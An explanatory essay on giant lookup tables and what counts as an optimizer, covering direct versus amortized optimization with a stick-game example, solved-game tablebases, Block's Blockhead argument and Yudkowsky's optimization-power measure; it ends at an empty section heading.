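# Giant lookup tables and the question of what counts as an optimizer

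## Direct search, amortized optimization and lookup tables

A lookup table is a stored list of inputs with one output for each. A machine that uses one finds the row for its current input and returns the output without working anything out. A giant lookup table, or GLUT, has a row for every input that a person or an agent could meet. Nobody could build one for ordinary conversation, but philosophers of mind have argued about such tables for decades, and AI researchers have taken up the argument, because such a table could give the same answers as a thinking person or a program that plans ahead. People disagree about whether the table would then be intelligent, or whether it would be an optimizer, meaning a system that picks out good options by some standard. Some judge by what the table does, others by what goes on inside it, where it came from or how big it is.

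### A stick game with three players

Two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stick wins. In his lecture notes *Game Theory*, Ferguson solves this game by working back from the end. With one, two or three sticks left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, every move leaves the opponent one, two or three, so the player to move loses. With five, six or seven left, the player to move can cut the pile to four and win. With eight left, every move leaves five, six or seven, so the player to move loses again. The pattern continues, and anyone who has to move from a multiple of four loses against good play. From 21, the only winning move is to take one stick and leave 20.

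Consider three programs that play this game.

The search program contains only the rules. At each turn it plays out the possible continuations to the end and picks a move after which the opponent cannot force a win. From 21 sticks the game can run in 223,317 ways, and a search with no shortcuts goes through all of them.

The table program has 21 rows, one for each pile size, and each row lists a move. The moves for piles of 1 to 4 sticks are 1, 2, 3 and 1. This sequence repeats up to 20 sticks, and the move for 21 is 1.

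The rule program divides the number of sticks, n, by four and takes the remainder, which mathematicians write as n mod 4.

When n is a multiple of four, the remainder is zero, which is not a legal move, and the search program finds only losing moves, with no basis for choosing among them. All three programs are therefore set to take one stick in that case. They then make the same move at every pile from 1 to 21, and an opponent who saw only the moves could not tell which program was playing.

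If the game starts with 30 sticks, the search program needs more time, because the game can run in almost 54 million ways, but it finds the right move, which is to take two and leave 28. The rule program also takes two, since 30 mod 4 is 2. The table has no row for 30, so the table program's move depends on something outside the table, such as a default that the programmer chose for missing rows. If the default is one stick, the program leaves 29, and a competent opponent takes one, leaves 28 and wins.

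Go back to 21 sticks, but let the players take up to four at a time. By the same reasoning as before, the losing piles are now the multiples of five. The table program and the rule program still open correctly, by luck: they take one stick and leave 20, which is a multiple of five as well as of four. Then they go wrong. If the opponent takes one, two or three sticks, the pile stands at 19, 18 or 17, and both programs cut it to 16, from which the opponent takes one and reaches 15. (If the opponent takes four, the luck holds for another turn, because the convention for multiples of four happens to produce the right move.)

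The search program plays the changed game perfectly if someone gives it the new rule. With the old list of legal moves, it would play exactly as badly as the other two. Its advantage is that it calculates each move from the rules, so changing one line of the program changes every move that depends on it. The table and the remainder rule contain only consequences of the old rules, and neither shows what those rules were.

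### Paying for the search in advance

Each of these programs carries out a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history of inputs. In the stick game, the history is the whole sequence of moves so far, and from 21 sticks there are 266,079 sequences that leave at least one stick to take. A table needs only 21 rows because only the size of the pile matters. The programs share one policy for piles of up to 21 sticks, but they choose their moves in different ways.

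The usual names for the routes come from machine learning, and Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, brought them into the discussion of AI safety. Direct optimization means searching for the best answer to each case when it arises, as a chess program does when it builds a new tree of moves every turn. Amortized optimization means doing the search in advance, by learning or storing a map from cases to good answers. Millidge puts most present-day machine learning in this class, since a trained network turns an input into an output in one pass without solving a new problem each time. The essay also argues that the two kinds differ in safety, which depends in part on whether trained networks search when they run.

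To amortize a cost is to spread it out. According to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), the term entered the field through variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions. In one of the tutorial's examples, a trained model solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

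In symbols, let x be a case, y a candidate answer and f(y; x) the cost of giving that answer in that case. A direct optimizer computes

$$y^*(x) = \arg\min_y f(y; x)$$

and does so again for every new x. An amortized optimizer starts from a collection of N cases with stored answers, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), and a function h with adjustable numbers φ. Training looks for the setting of φ that brings the outputs of h closest to the stored answers on average:

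$$\hat{\varphi} = \arg\min_{\varphi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i, h_{\varphi}(x_i)\big)$$

Here ℓ is a loss, which measures how far an output is from the stored answer. When a new case x arrives, the system returns the output of h for x, using the trained value of φ. Minimization still occurs, but it is over φ and happens once, before x arrives.

Millidge wrote the two formulas for a narrower problem, estimating the parameters of a probability distribution, and a reader pointed out faults in the notation in a comment under the essay. The formula for direct optimization compares a distribution over parameters with a joint distribution over parameters and data, where one would expect the distribution of the parameters given the data. The formula for amortized optimization minimizes over one symbol and uses another for the result. Neither fault affects the idea. With the data held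 fixed, the two versions of the direct formula differ by a constant, so they have their minimum in the same place. The version above is close to the one the commenter proposed.

Amos also distinguishes fully amortized from semi-amortized models. A fully amortized model has no access to the cost f after training, while a semi-amortized model does and typically uses it to improve a learned guess over a few steps. The stick-playing table and rule programs are fully amortized because neither contains anything that scores a move.

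Many real systems combine direct and amortized optimization. The Go program AlphaGo searches a tree of moves, but uses learned estimates to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. Search can also produce better answers for a network to train on. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), another writer's summary of Millidge's essay, therefore treats the two approaches as the ends of a spectrum.

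### The table as a limit

The training formula restricts h to the functions that some setting of φ can produce. A small network can produce only some functions, and it has to fit the stored answers as well as those functions allow. Now drop the restriction and let h be any function whatever. Suppose that the loss is zero when the output equals the stored answer and positive otherwise, and that each case occurs once in the data. The quantity to minimize is then, apart from the factor 1/N,

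$$\ell\big(y_1, h(x_1)\big) + \ell\big(y_2, h(x_2)\big) + \dots + \ell\big(y_N, h(x_N)\big)$$

The output h(x₁) occurs in the first term and nowhere else. One can therefore choose it without disturbing any other term, and the best choice is y₁. The same holds for every other case in the data, so the minimum is zero, and h reaches it exactly when

$$h(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } N$$

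For a case x outside the data, h(x) appears in no term, so its value doesn't affect the total. The solutions are therefore all the functions that match the stored answers, whatever they output elsewhere. They have the list of N pairs in common, which is a lookup table. The table program's trouble with 30 sticks is an example, since its 21 rows don't constrain what it does in that case.

The assumption that each case has a single stored answer matters here. If the same case occurs several times with different answers, h can still give only one output, and the output that minimizes a squared-distance loss is the mean of those answers. Amos warns that training on stored solutions can fail for this reason when the best answer is not unique. In one of Ferguson's variants of the stick game, players may take one, three or four sticks, but not two. With three left, taking three wins at once, and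 taking one also wins because the opponent must then take one of the remaining two and leave the last. A learner that averages these two winning moves takes two, which is illegal. Fixing a single move for the lost piles, as in the original game, avoids the problem.

If the data contain every possible case and each stored answer is the best one, so that yᵢ = y*(xᵢ), then h equals y* everywhere. The table has the same policy as an exact direct optimizer, and no test of outputs alone can distinguish them. Both conditions are necessary, because a table may do anything in cases missing from its data, and a table filled from a weak player's games plays like that player.

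Training does not require stored answers. Amos describes a second method, which adjusts h to lower the average of f(h(x); x), the objective evaluated at h's own outputs. If h can be any function, then as before, its output can be chosen separately for each case, and the best choice is the one that minimizes f. For every case with nonzero probability, training therefore ends at the direct optimizer's answer, and the result is again a table of best answers.

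The remainder rule also scores a perfect zero on the 21 rows. So does the rule "take n mod 4 up to 21 sticks, and three sticks from any larger pile", which no one would choose. All of these agree on the 21 rows, so the data give no reason to prefer one over another. The natural reason to prefer the remainder rule is that it compresses the most. The extremes are the table, which compresses nothing because every new pile needs its own row and no row has any bearing on another, and the remainder rule, which covers piles of every size in one short line. Partial compression is also possible. In Ferguson's variant with moves of one, three or four, the losing piles are those that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by seven, so a program could store seven rows and use the remainder to pick the row.

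Compression lets the rule program generalize, meaning that it gives good answers to inputs that were neither stored nor used in training. It handles 30 sticks because a regularity in the first 21 piles continues beyond them. When the legal moves change, that regularity no longer holds, and both the rule and the table fail.

### Do the two kinds converge?

The table of best answers does not fit easily with Millidge's claim that, with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution while an amortized optimizer finds the best statistical model of the solutions in its data. The 2023 summary repeats this claim.

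This is right for a fixed body of data, and the derivation above shows why. A table of moves from amateur chess games remains a table of amateur moves however long the computer runs. Millidge gives the example of a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100. The training text contains no such book, so fitting that text more closely brings the model's output closer to what people in 2022 would have written under that title.

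In another comment under the essay, a reader objects that the answer depends on how the computing power is used. Someone with an unlimited supply would use it to generate more experience rather than to fit the same data ever more closely. A learner with unlimited experience would find whatever the direct optimizer would have found, unless its way of exploring kept it out of some situations.

A theorem from 1992 supports the objection for at least one method. Q-learning, which Millidge lists among the amortized methods, keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state x. After each action it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

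$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(x',b)\right]$$

In this formula, r is the reward received, x′ the state that followed, α the size of the adjustment, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that in a finite world these estimates converge with probability 1 to the true values of acting optimally. The proof requires that the learner try every action in every state infinitely often, that the rewards be bounded, and that the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. Once the estimates have converged, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action acts as well as any planner could.

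An amortized learner can therefore reach exactly the same answers as a direct optimizer, and Millidge's claim holds only where someone has fixed the stored answers beforehand and they fall short of the best. The theorem requires the learner to try every action in every state, which is the same complete coverage that made the table equal to the direct optimizer. The proof also assumes that the estimates are stored in a lookup table, with a separate entry for each state and action. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations. A network that shares its parameters across states loses this guarantee, but it can respond in states it has never visited.

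### Tables for solved games

People have built tables with complete coverage and perfect answers for games much larger than the stick game. One such game is Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into an upright grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four wins. Mathematicians worked out in 1988 who wins from the empty board, but a table of every position seemed infeasible until Böck (2025) produced one in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*. It covers 4,531,985,219,092 positions.

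Böck's program starts from the empty board and computes the set of all positions that one disc can produce, then two discs, and so on to the full board of 42. It then works backwards one disc at a time, labelling every position as a win, draw or loss for the player to move. A position in which the previous player has just completed a line is a loss, and a full board without a line is a draw. Any other position is a win if some move leads to a position that the opponent loses, a draw if no move does but some move leads to a draw, and otherwise a loss. The backward pass is Ferguson's method for the sticks with draws added. Of the seven opening moves, one wins (the centre column), two draw and four lose.

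The computation took 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the finished table fills 89.6 GB, or about a sixth of a bit per position. A plain list of wins, draws and losses would need more than one and a half bits per position, or roughly 900 GB. Böck compressed the table by storing the labels as decision diagrams, which merge positions that share a pattern. Looking up a position therefore takes a little more work than finding a row, because the program has to follow a path through a diagram, answering a yes-or-no question about the board at each of at most 50 steps.

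The table also stores outcomes, not moves. A program that plays from it has to list the legal moves, look up the position each would produce and pick the best. This is a search one move deep under the usual definition of search, which is generating candidate answers and comparing them by a standard before outputting one. It is enough to win any won position, since the game cannot last beyond 42 discs. It does not find the quickest win, so Böck added a deeper search that consults the table along the way. This search takes 9.2 seconds to confirm that the first player can win with the 41st disc, compared with 128 seconds without the table. At that rate, about 1,400 searches of the same size would amortize, in the accounting sense, the 47 hours spent building the table.

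Chess has tables only for its endings. Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo completed the first free set for all positions with up to seven pieces, kings included, in 2018. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reported at the time that the tables store the 423,836,835,667,331 positions with exactly seven pieces in 18.4 TB, or about 0.35 bits each. The work took five months. One set of files gives the outcome of each position, and another gives the distance to a capture, a pawn move or checkmate. A chess program needs the distance as well, because a player who only stays in won positions can shuffle pieces back and forth without ever winning.

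A game of chess begins with 32 pieces, and work on endgame tables has reached eight. In February 2026 the chess server Lichess released a partial eight-piece table, built by Marc Bourzutschky, of positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's way to promotion. According to Lichess' *Op1*, it holds about 500 trillion positions in 63 TiB. These make up only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in actual games. The table also contains play that no human would find. IRL Chess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) points to a position that takes 584 moves to win. A complete eight-piece table would have to cover about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions, some ninety times as many as with seven pieces, and Lichess sees no prospect of one yet.

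## Block's argument that a table is not intelligent

Few people would say that a table of Connect Four positions has a mind, however well it plays. A table that could hold a conversation is a harder case, because conversation is one of the main ways people recognize thought in each other. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) based a test for machines on conversation. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is the computer. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of how often the interrogator would be wrong.

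In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described a way to beat this test in their preface to *Automata Studies*. A designer could in principle give a machine a dictionary with a response to every possible input, given everything that had come before it. They wrote that such a machine would surely pass, but that looking up answers is not what people usually mean by thinking. James Culbertson's paper "Some Uneconomical Robots", in the same volume, describes machines that can reproduce any finite pattern of behaviour if the builder has enough parts.

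The philosopher Ned Block turned the idea into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The paper mentions an earlier sketch of the machine in his *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), which is better known for another example, in which a billion people linked by radio run an artificial body. Each person carries out one line of a table that gives the output and next state for a given current state and input. The table has to reproduce the organization of a human mind, which the 1981 machine lacks. Block doubts above all that the system of people would feel anything.

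Philosophers now call the machine in Block's 1981 paper Blockhead, but Block did not coin the name. He left the machine unnamed in the paper, and in his course sheet *Minds and Machines* he refers students to a textbook chapter by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson for the term. Jackson had already called the name traditional in 1993.

### The definition under attack

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, so even a dull person is intelligent in this sense. The dispute is about whether a table thinks at all, rather than how clever it is.

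Block sets out to refute a definition of intelligence based on a repaired version of Turing's test. If "intelligent" meant "passes the test", the test could never be wrong, yet a thinking machine might fail it because of an irrelevant fault and a thoughtless one might pass by luck. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass avoids this problem, but the definition still depends on the judges, who may reject a thinking machine for its odd style or accept a thoughtless one. Block's example of the second error is a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. It picked out key words and returned stock replies, and a version of it takes two hundred lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

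Block therefore removes the judge and supposes that someone has defined a "sensible" reply without circularity. This concedes a lot to his opponents. In a later text, he objects that defining intelligence by sensible answers defines one mental notion in terms of another, but in 1981 he does not rely on this objection and attacks the definition in its strongest form.

The opponents are behaviourists, who hold that having a mental state is a matter of behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. Philosophers already had three standard objections to this view:

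- Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that a desire leads to different behaviour depending on what else is in the person's mind. Someone who wants an ice cream will not reach for one if they believe that it is axle grease, so nobody can list the behaviour that goes with the desire without mentioning other mental states.
- Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors, who feel pain and never show it, or who show it and never feel it.
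- Paralysed people, and brains kept alive in vats, can be in pain without any disposition to act.

Block argues that, applied to intelligence, these objections show only that a thinking being may lack the disposition to answer sensibly, for instance because it is paralysed or prefers to play dumb. They don't show that an unthinking thing could have the disposition. Someone can pretend to be in pain, but anyone who could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would, it seems, have to be intelligent.

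A change of one word deals with the other half. To a first approximation, a disposition consists of conditionals of the form

$$\text{if input } i \text{ occurs, the system gives output } o$$

while a capacity consists of conditionals that also mention an internal state s:

$$\text{if the system is in state } s \text{ and input } i \text{ occurs, it gives output } o$$

The state might include working fingers, or a wish to answer well. The paralysed person and the actor who plays dumb then both have the capacity to answer sensibly, since they would do so in the right state. Block calls the resulting definition the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. It defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs. A strict behaviourist might object to any mention of internal states, but Block allows it because he means to show that the definition fails even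 with this concession.

### The machine

Block considers every string of sentences that a person could type within an hour. The number of strings is finite, because English has finitely many words and a person can make only so many keystrokes in an hour. He calls a string sensible if it reads as a conversation in which every even-numbered sentence is a reasonable reply to what came before. A nonsensical reply counts as reasonable if the conversation opens with a request for nonsense. In his thought experiment, a large, well-funded team writes down all the sensible strings. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine a definite person giving them, such as Block's Aunt Bertha answering questions at a teletype.

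The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds every string on its list that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C. The machine finds every string that begins with A, B, C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

In another version, the programmers choose a single reply at each point and store the conversations as a tree. Each remark the interrogator might make has its own branch, which leads to the reply and then splits into branches for the interrogator's possible next remarks. Conversations that begin the same way share the first part of the tree.

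The stick game shows how the two versions compare. Suppose that there are 20 sticks and the opponent moves first. The machine wins by answering each move so that the pair removes four sticks. The game lasts five rounds, the opponent has three possible moves in each, and so there are 3⁵ = 243 games to store. Each has ten moves, which makes 2,430 moves on the list. The tree needs only

$$2 \times (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243) = 726$$

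because games share their openings. The table program needed only a row for each pile size, but a conversation has no such obvious summary. A good answer to "Why?" depends on what the speakers said before, so the machine has to look up the entire exchange so far.

Block calls the devices a string-searcher and a tree-searcher, but they only find the entries that match the conversation, which is not the kind of search a direct optimizer does. When several strings match, the string-searcher picks one without evaluating them. The tree-searcher is a giant lookup table in the strict sense, with one stored output for every history of inputs.

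The construction also extends beyond typing. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. A picture with k dots can take 2ᵏ forms, and a series of m pictures can take 2ᵏᵐ, which is finite for any k and m. If the Martians are otherwise like people, their eyes are no reason to deny that they think. Programmers could in principle list a response for each series of inputs that such a being could receive and put the list into a robot, which would then act as sensibly as the Martian in every situation. Block believes that the same would work for humans, because fine enough rounding of the signals that reach the senses would make no difference to the brain or to behaviour.

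### From the machine to psychologism

The machine can reply sensibly to whatever the interrogator types, so it is intelligent according to the neo-Turing Test conception. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If Block is right, the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and the conception is false.

The paper also defends psychologism, Block's name for the thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. More exactly, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in their processing in a way that makes one intelligent and the other not. The string machine example does not quite prove this, because the machine's replies have to be sensible but need not match any real person's. Block admits this, so he supposes that the programmers have a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha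 and use it to work out exactly what she would say at each point. For as long as the table lasts, it then gives the same replies as Aunt Bertha to the same remarks. Since only she thinks, the difference must lie in what happens between remark and reply.

Psychologism allows thinking things to work differently from people. In another story, Block imagines that people trade with Martians, enjoy their films and write for their journals, then discover that Martian minds work differently from human ones. For example, one kind of mind might draw inferences directly from sentences in ordinary language, while the other first translates them into a language that makes their logical form plain. Block argues that it would be chauvinism to conclude from this that Martians don't think. Psychologism excludes at least one way of producing sensible replies but may allow many others.

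Comparing the table with a two-way radio shows why the table is such a good counterexample to behaviourism. A radio with an intelligent person at the other end also gives sensible replies, and the intelligence in them is not the radio's own. But the radio itself has no capacity to reply, because the person must hear each question and think of an answer. The table's programmers finish their work before the interrogator types a word, and the table could still answer after they had all died. A behaviourist can therefore dismiss the radio because it lacks the relevant capacity, but cannot dismiss the table for that reason.

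A person could also play the machine's part. Someone who understands only English might memorize replies in Chinese, and someone with a photographic memory could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation by reciting strings that a team of philosophers had written. Block grants that a performer who wants to look clever must have at least some power of thought, so the perfect actors could not show that intelligent behaviour is possible without any intelligence behind it. He thinks the machine does show this, because it has no desires or other mental states.

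Block's argument may not count against Turing himself. In a 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland argues that Turing never tried to define thinking. Turing offered a criterion for it, and allowed that a machine might think but fail the test because its thinking was so unlike a human's. On Copeland's reading, Turing claimed only that anything that passes the test in the actual world thinks, so a table that could exist only in a very different world is not a counterexample. The neo-Turing Test conception makes the stronger claim that intelligence is the same thing as the capacity for sensible replies, so Block can answer complaints about the table's impossible size by saying that it only has to be logically possible.

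### Borrowed intelligence

Block attributes the intelligence in the table's replies to its programmers because they put every reply on the tape in advance. If the table answers with a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as an answer to that very conversation. Block does not think the same is true of every machine. People who built a thinking machine would presumably give it general ways of learning and solving problems, and whatever it then worked out would be its own achievement, just as children's intelligence is their own even if their parents did most to produce it.

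This explains who deserves credit for the pun, but it can't be the whole reason for denying that the table thinks. A program filled Böck's Connect Four table without anyone thinking of the entries one by one. Block says in a note that the conversation machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing is of the most elementary kind.

### The charge of redefinition

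People usually judge intelligence by what someone says and does, but Block argues that the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances, so his condition about the inside of the machine doesn't give the word a new meaning. His example is a chess player called Jones, who faces two grandmasters at once, playing Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply back onto the first, and continues in this way, so that the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Jones is certain to score one point from the two games, either by a win and a loss or by two draws. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story is true.) Anyone who learns of the method stops treating the games as evidence of genius, and doesn't have to redefine "intelligent" to do so.

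But Jones is more like the radio than the table. If the grandmasters went home, Jones would have no moves to copy and no special capacity for chess. His story shows only that a performance can mislead. Block needs the table to show that a capacity can mislead too, and the verdict on the table is more open to dispute.

Block also appeals to Putnam's theory of words for natural kinds. A metal can look like gold and pass the everyday tests for it, and chemists may still find that it is something else. This finding does not change the meaning of "gold", because the word always referred to the kind of stuff the familiar samples are made of. Similarly, something might pass every everyday test for intelligence without belonging to the same kind as human thinking.

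Judging intelligence by internal processing invites the charge of chauvinism that Block wanted to avoid. If "intelligence" refers to the human kind of processing, a being with very different processing could have its own word, "shmintelligence", that excludes people, and there would be no reason to think one better than the other. Block replies that merely differing from human beings doesn't matter, since his imagined Martians also differ and they think. He says the table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles to learning and problem solving, though he wishes he could be more specific.

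Block argues that if someone's definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, one could reject it without having a better one. This is a fair reply to anyone who finds it equally obvious that the table does not think. Not everyone does, and the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami has argued that Block's argument is unsound. A behaviourist who does not find it absurd to call the table intelligent will ask what it lacks, and "richness" names the missing property without explaining it.

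### If people were tables

Suppose psychologists found that human beings, Block included, also produce their remarks by looking them up. Block is not sure what he would then say about human intelligence, but he finds no plausible answer that harms his argument. If the word "intelligence" refers to human processing, whatever that turns out to be, he would have to admit that the table is intelligent. But he would be admitting this only about the imagined situation, just as an atheist can agree that if he were God, God would exist, and still be an atheist. Block had used the same comparison in *Troubles with Functionalism* to answer people who asked what he would say if X-rays showed trained fleas running his head.

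Block argues in a note that the meaning of "intelligent" has limits. Tigers might turn out to be automata, but they could hardly turn out to be ideas, because an idea doesn't meet the minimum description of a tiger. He thinks looking up strings doesn't meet the minimum description of intelligence either. On his view, if people turned out to work by looking up strings, they would never have been intelligent.

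If the meaning of "intelligent" depends on how human psychology turns out to work, then Block's conclusion that the table is not intelligent rests partly on the empirical claim that people do not work by lookup. Block considers this claim safe. Readers of his paper can easily think of objections to it, and if they were lookup tables, someone would have had to predict his sentences long ago, write an objection to each, and put both into the readers' brains.

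### Conversations without a time limit

The programmers have to know how long the test will last. Past the hour, the machine would have no more replies, whereas Aunt Bertha could go on. This matters because the argument for psychologism needs two systems with exactly the same capacities. Block replies that programmers could in principle fill a table for a test of any given length, and that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. Even if medicine abolished death from old age, accidents would still kill people eventually, and the programmers could provide enough strings for the median lifetime.

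A better version of the objection draws on Noam Chomsky's view that people can understand sentences of any length, if one disregards boredom, limited memory, death and other things that get in the way. With the same allowances, a person could presumably converse forever, while the table could not. Block accepts this but says that the objector has given up behaviourism, because stating the allowances requires a theory of what goes on inside a person. The theory has to separate the mechanisms for language from those for memory, motivation and emotion, and then say what the language mechanisms would do if the others never interfered.

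The concession matters because there is a real difference between the person and the table. With enough memory, a person's ways of producing replies would presumably keep working past the end of any given table, while someone would have to write new rows for the table. The remainder rule and the stick table differed in a similar way once the pile grew past 21.

The objector could try to stay a behaviourist by disregarding only death. Block answers that memory then becomes the limit. People who cannot erase their long-term memories will eventually run out of room and stop being able to converse, and even people who can erase them have finite memories. If a person can retain no more than two hundred years of conversation, ingenious enough programmers might write conversations that run for a thousand years and then loop back to the beginning, so the machine could keep conversing forever. A being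 with a much larger memory would find this unbearably repetitive, but it would find human conversation just as repetitive. In Block's last variant, programmers keep adding new strings ahead of the conversation. This differs from the old fraud of hiding a person inside a machine, because the programmers never hear the questions and the machine still does the responding.

### From intelligence to optimization

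If Block is right about the table, any system that produces every reply by retrieving it from a store of finished replies lacks intelligence. The argument does not establish what kind of processing is enough for intelligence, or whether a system that stores some replies and works out others is intelligent. Block also doubts that all unintelligent systems with sensible behaviour have some interesting kind of processing in common. He suspects that a machine could imitate a person by computing the path of every particle in that person's body and still not think, but he only sketches an argument for this.

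Nor does the paper discuss optimizers. One way to extend its verdict to them would be to argue as follows:

1. A giant lookup table is not intelligent.
2. Every optimizer is intelligent.
3. Therefore a giant lookup table is not an optimizer.

The second premise is false if "intelligent" has the sense Block gives it. The search program for the stick game clearly optimizes directly, but hardly anyone would say that it thinks or reasons. So something can optimize without thinking, and the table might too.

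Another way would be to construct a parallel argument, starting by defining an optimizer as anything with the capacity to give a high-scoring output for every input in some range. Block's machine may not qualify, because its programmers list sensible replies without ranking them. A table of best answers, such as one for the stick game, does qualify. Rejecting this definition as Block rejected the neo-Turing Test conception requires a new premise, that whether something optimizes depends on how it arrives at its outputs and that retrieving a stored output does not count as optimizing.

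Nothing in Block's paper supports that premise. His argument about intelligence relies on an everyday concept and on people's reactions to examples such as Jones. "Optimizer" is a technical term with no such settled use. Someone can call a table an optimizer because it always picks a winning move, without suggesting that it thinks. If optimizing means comparing candidates by a standard at the moment of choice, the premise follows, because the stick table compares nothing when it plays. But then the definition alone excludes the table, and the thought experiment adds no further reason to exclude it.

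## The view that behaviour alone decides

On the behavioural account, an optimizer is anything that reliably brings about good results by some standard, and would also do so in the other cases it could meet. Computer scientists often talk this way. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) describes the usual meaning of "optimization algorithm" as a program that outputs an exact or approximate solution to an optimization problem. A complete table of best answers fits that description. A definition that requires comparing candidates at the moment of choice would exclude the table, but no one has to adopt that definition.

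One argument for the account is practical. An opponent loses from the same piles, after the same moves, whether they play the stick table or the search program. Anyone who wants to predict the game, bet on it or avoid losing it can treat the two programs alike, as long as the pile stays within the table's 21 rows.

Behaviourists about the mind also argue from how people learn words. *Seven anti-behaviorist cases* (2025), a blog post defending logical behaviourism, points out that people learned to use words such as "sad" by watching each other, without seeing what went on inside. On this argument, the words would still apply to a friend who turned out to run on a lookup table. The argument is weaker for "optimizer", because programmers use that word about code they can read.

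An argument by the computer scientist Drew McDermott carries over better to optimizers. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) starts with a program that models a person's mind and works out its replies from a store of beliefs. A judge can type only finitely many things in one turn, so a programmer could give the program a separate branch for each of them. Inside a branch the input is a known constant, so the programmer can compute the reply in advance and keep only the result. The same can be done for each later remark until the hour-long test ends. The result is a long list of if-statements equivalent to Block's table. None of these steps changes the program's replies, and compilers make similar changes to speed up ordinary programs. McDermott concludes that anyone who would credit the original program with mental states should credit the table with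 them too.

The stick game's search program can be converted into a table in the same way. Adding one branch for each pile, running the search in each branch and keeping only the move produces the table of 21 rows. Someone who thinks the optimizer disappeared during the conversion has to say when, and can reasonably answer that it disappeared gradually. After ten branches, the program looks up the move for ten piles and searches for the other eleven. Many small changes can add up to a large one, even if none of them affects the output.

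### How small a target the system hits

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure optimization that takes no account of how the system works. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks for an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and for the share of them that are at least as good as the one reached. If O is the set of possible outcomes, all equally likely without optimization, and o is the outcome reached, the optimization power in bits is

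$$-\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes in } O \text{ at least as good as } o}{\text{number of outcomes in } O}$$

Each additional bit means a target half the size.

Take a panel with ten lamps and a switch under each. The ten switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, and a setting is better the more switches match their lamps, with "on" under a lit lamp and "off" under a dark one. A search program goes through all 1,024 settings, counts the matches in each and chooses the best. A rule program copies each lamp to its switch. A table program has 1,024 rows, one for each pattern of lamps, and returns the setting stored there. All three reach the only setting with ten matches, and all three score

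$$-\log_2 \frac{1}{1024} = 10 \text{ bits}$$

If one row of the table has a single switch wrong, the table gets nine matches for that pattern. Eleven settings do at least that well (the perfect one and the ten with one mismatch), so the score falls to about 6.5 bits. A search program that stopped early at the same setting would get the same score.

A single result can be luck, since a broken machine that always leaves every switch off scores ten bits when all the lamps happen to be dark. But it averages only about 1.1 bits over the 1,024 patterns, while the three working programs average ten. The averaged measure therefore distinguishes a good table from a broken machine, but not from a searcher.

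Yudkowsky seems to accept this kind of result. A program that played provably perfect checkers had recently appeared, and readers of his essay *Measuring Optimization Power* disagreed about whether it optimized anything. In a comment that appears to be his, Yudkowsky calls the program the most powerful optimizer possible for checkers from the usual starting position, though perhaps not the most efficient. A table of the same moves would reach the same outcomes and have the same power.

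Several readers objected that the measure ignores how hard a task is. One compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same, and in the second, the bits must encode a pleasant song. Only two outputs satisfy the first condition, so meeting it counts as almost ten million bits of optimization power, although a few lines of code can do it. The song scores lower, although it is much harder to produce. The reply was that alternating bits seem easy only to someone who sees the pattern. Someone who could only submit guesses and learn whether each was right would find them harder to produce than the song.

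Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. That one stored string gives the idiot more optimization power than Einstein. A giant lookup table is similar, but it has a great many stored strings. Yudkowsky can accept that both have power without calling them intelligent, because the essay defines intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains. A later commenter distinguished power, which other people can observe without caring how a mind searches, from effort, which depends on the method. The behavioural account defines optimizing by power, while the objection that the table does no work when it runs is about effort.

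### A robot run by a table

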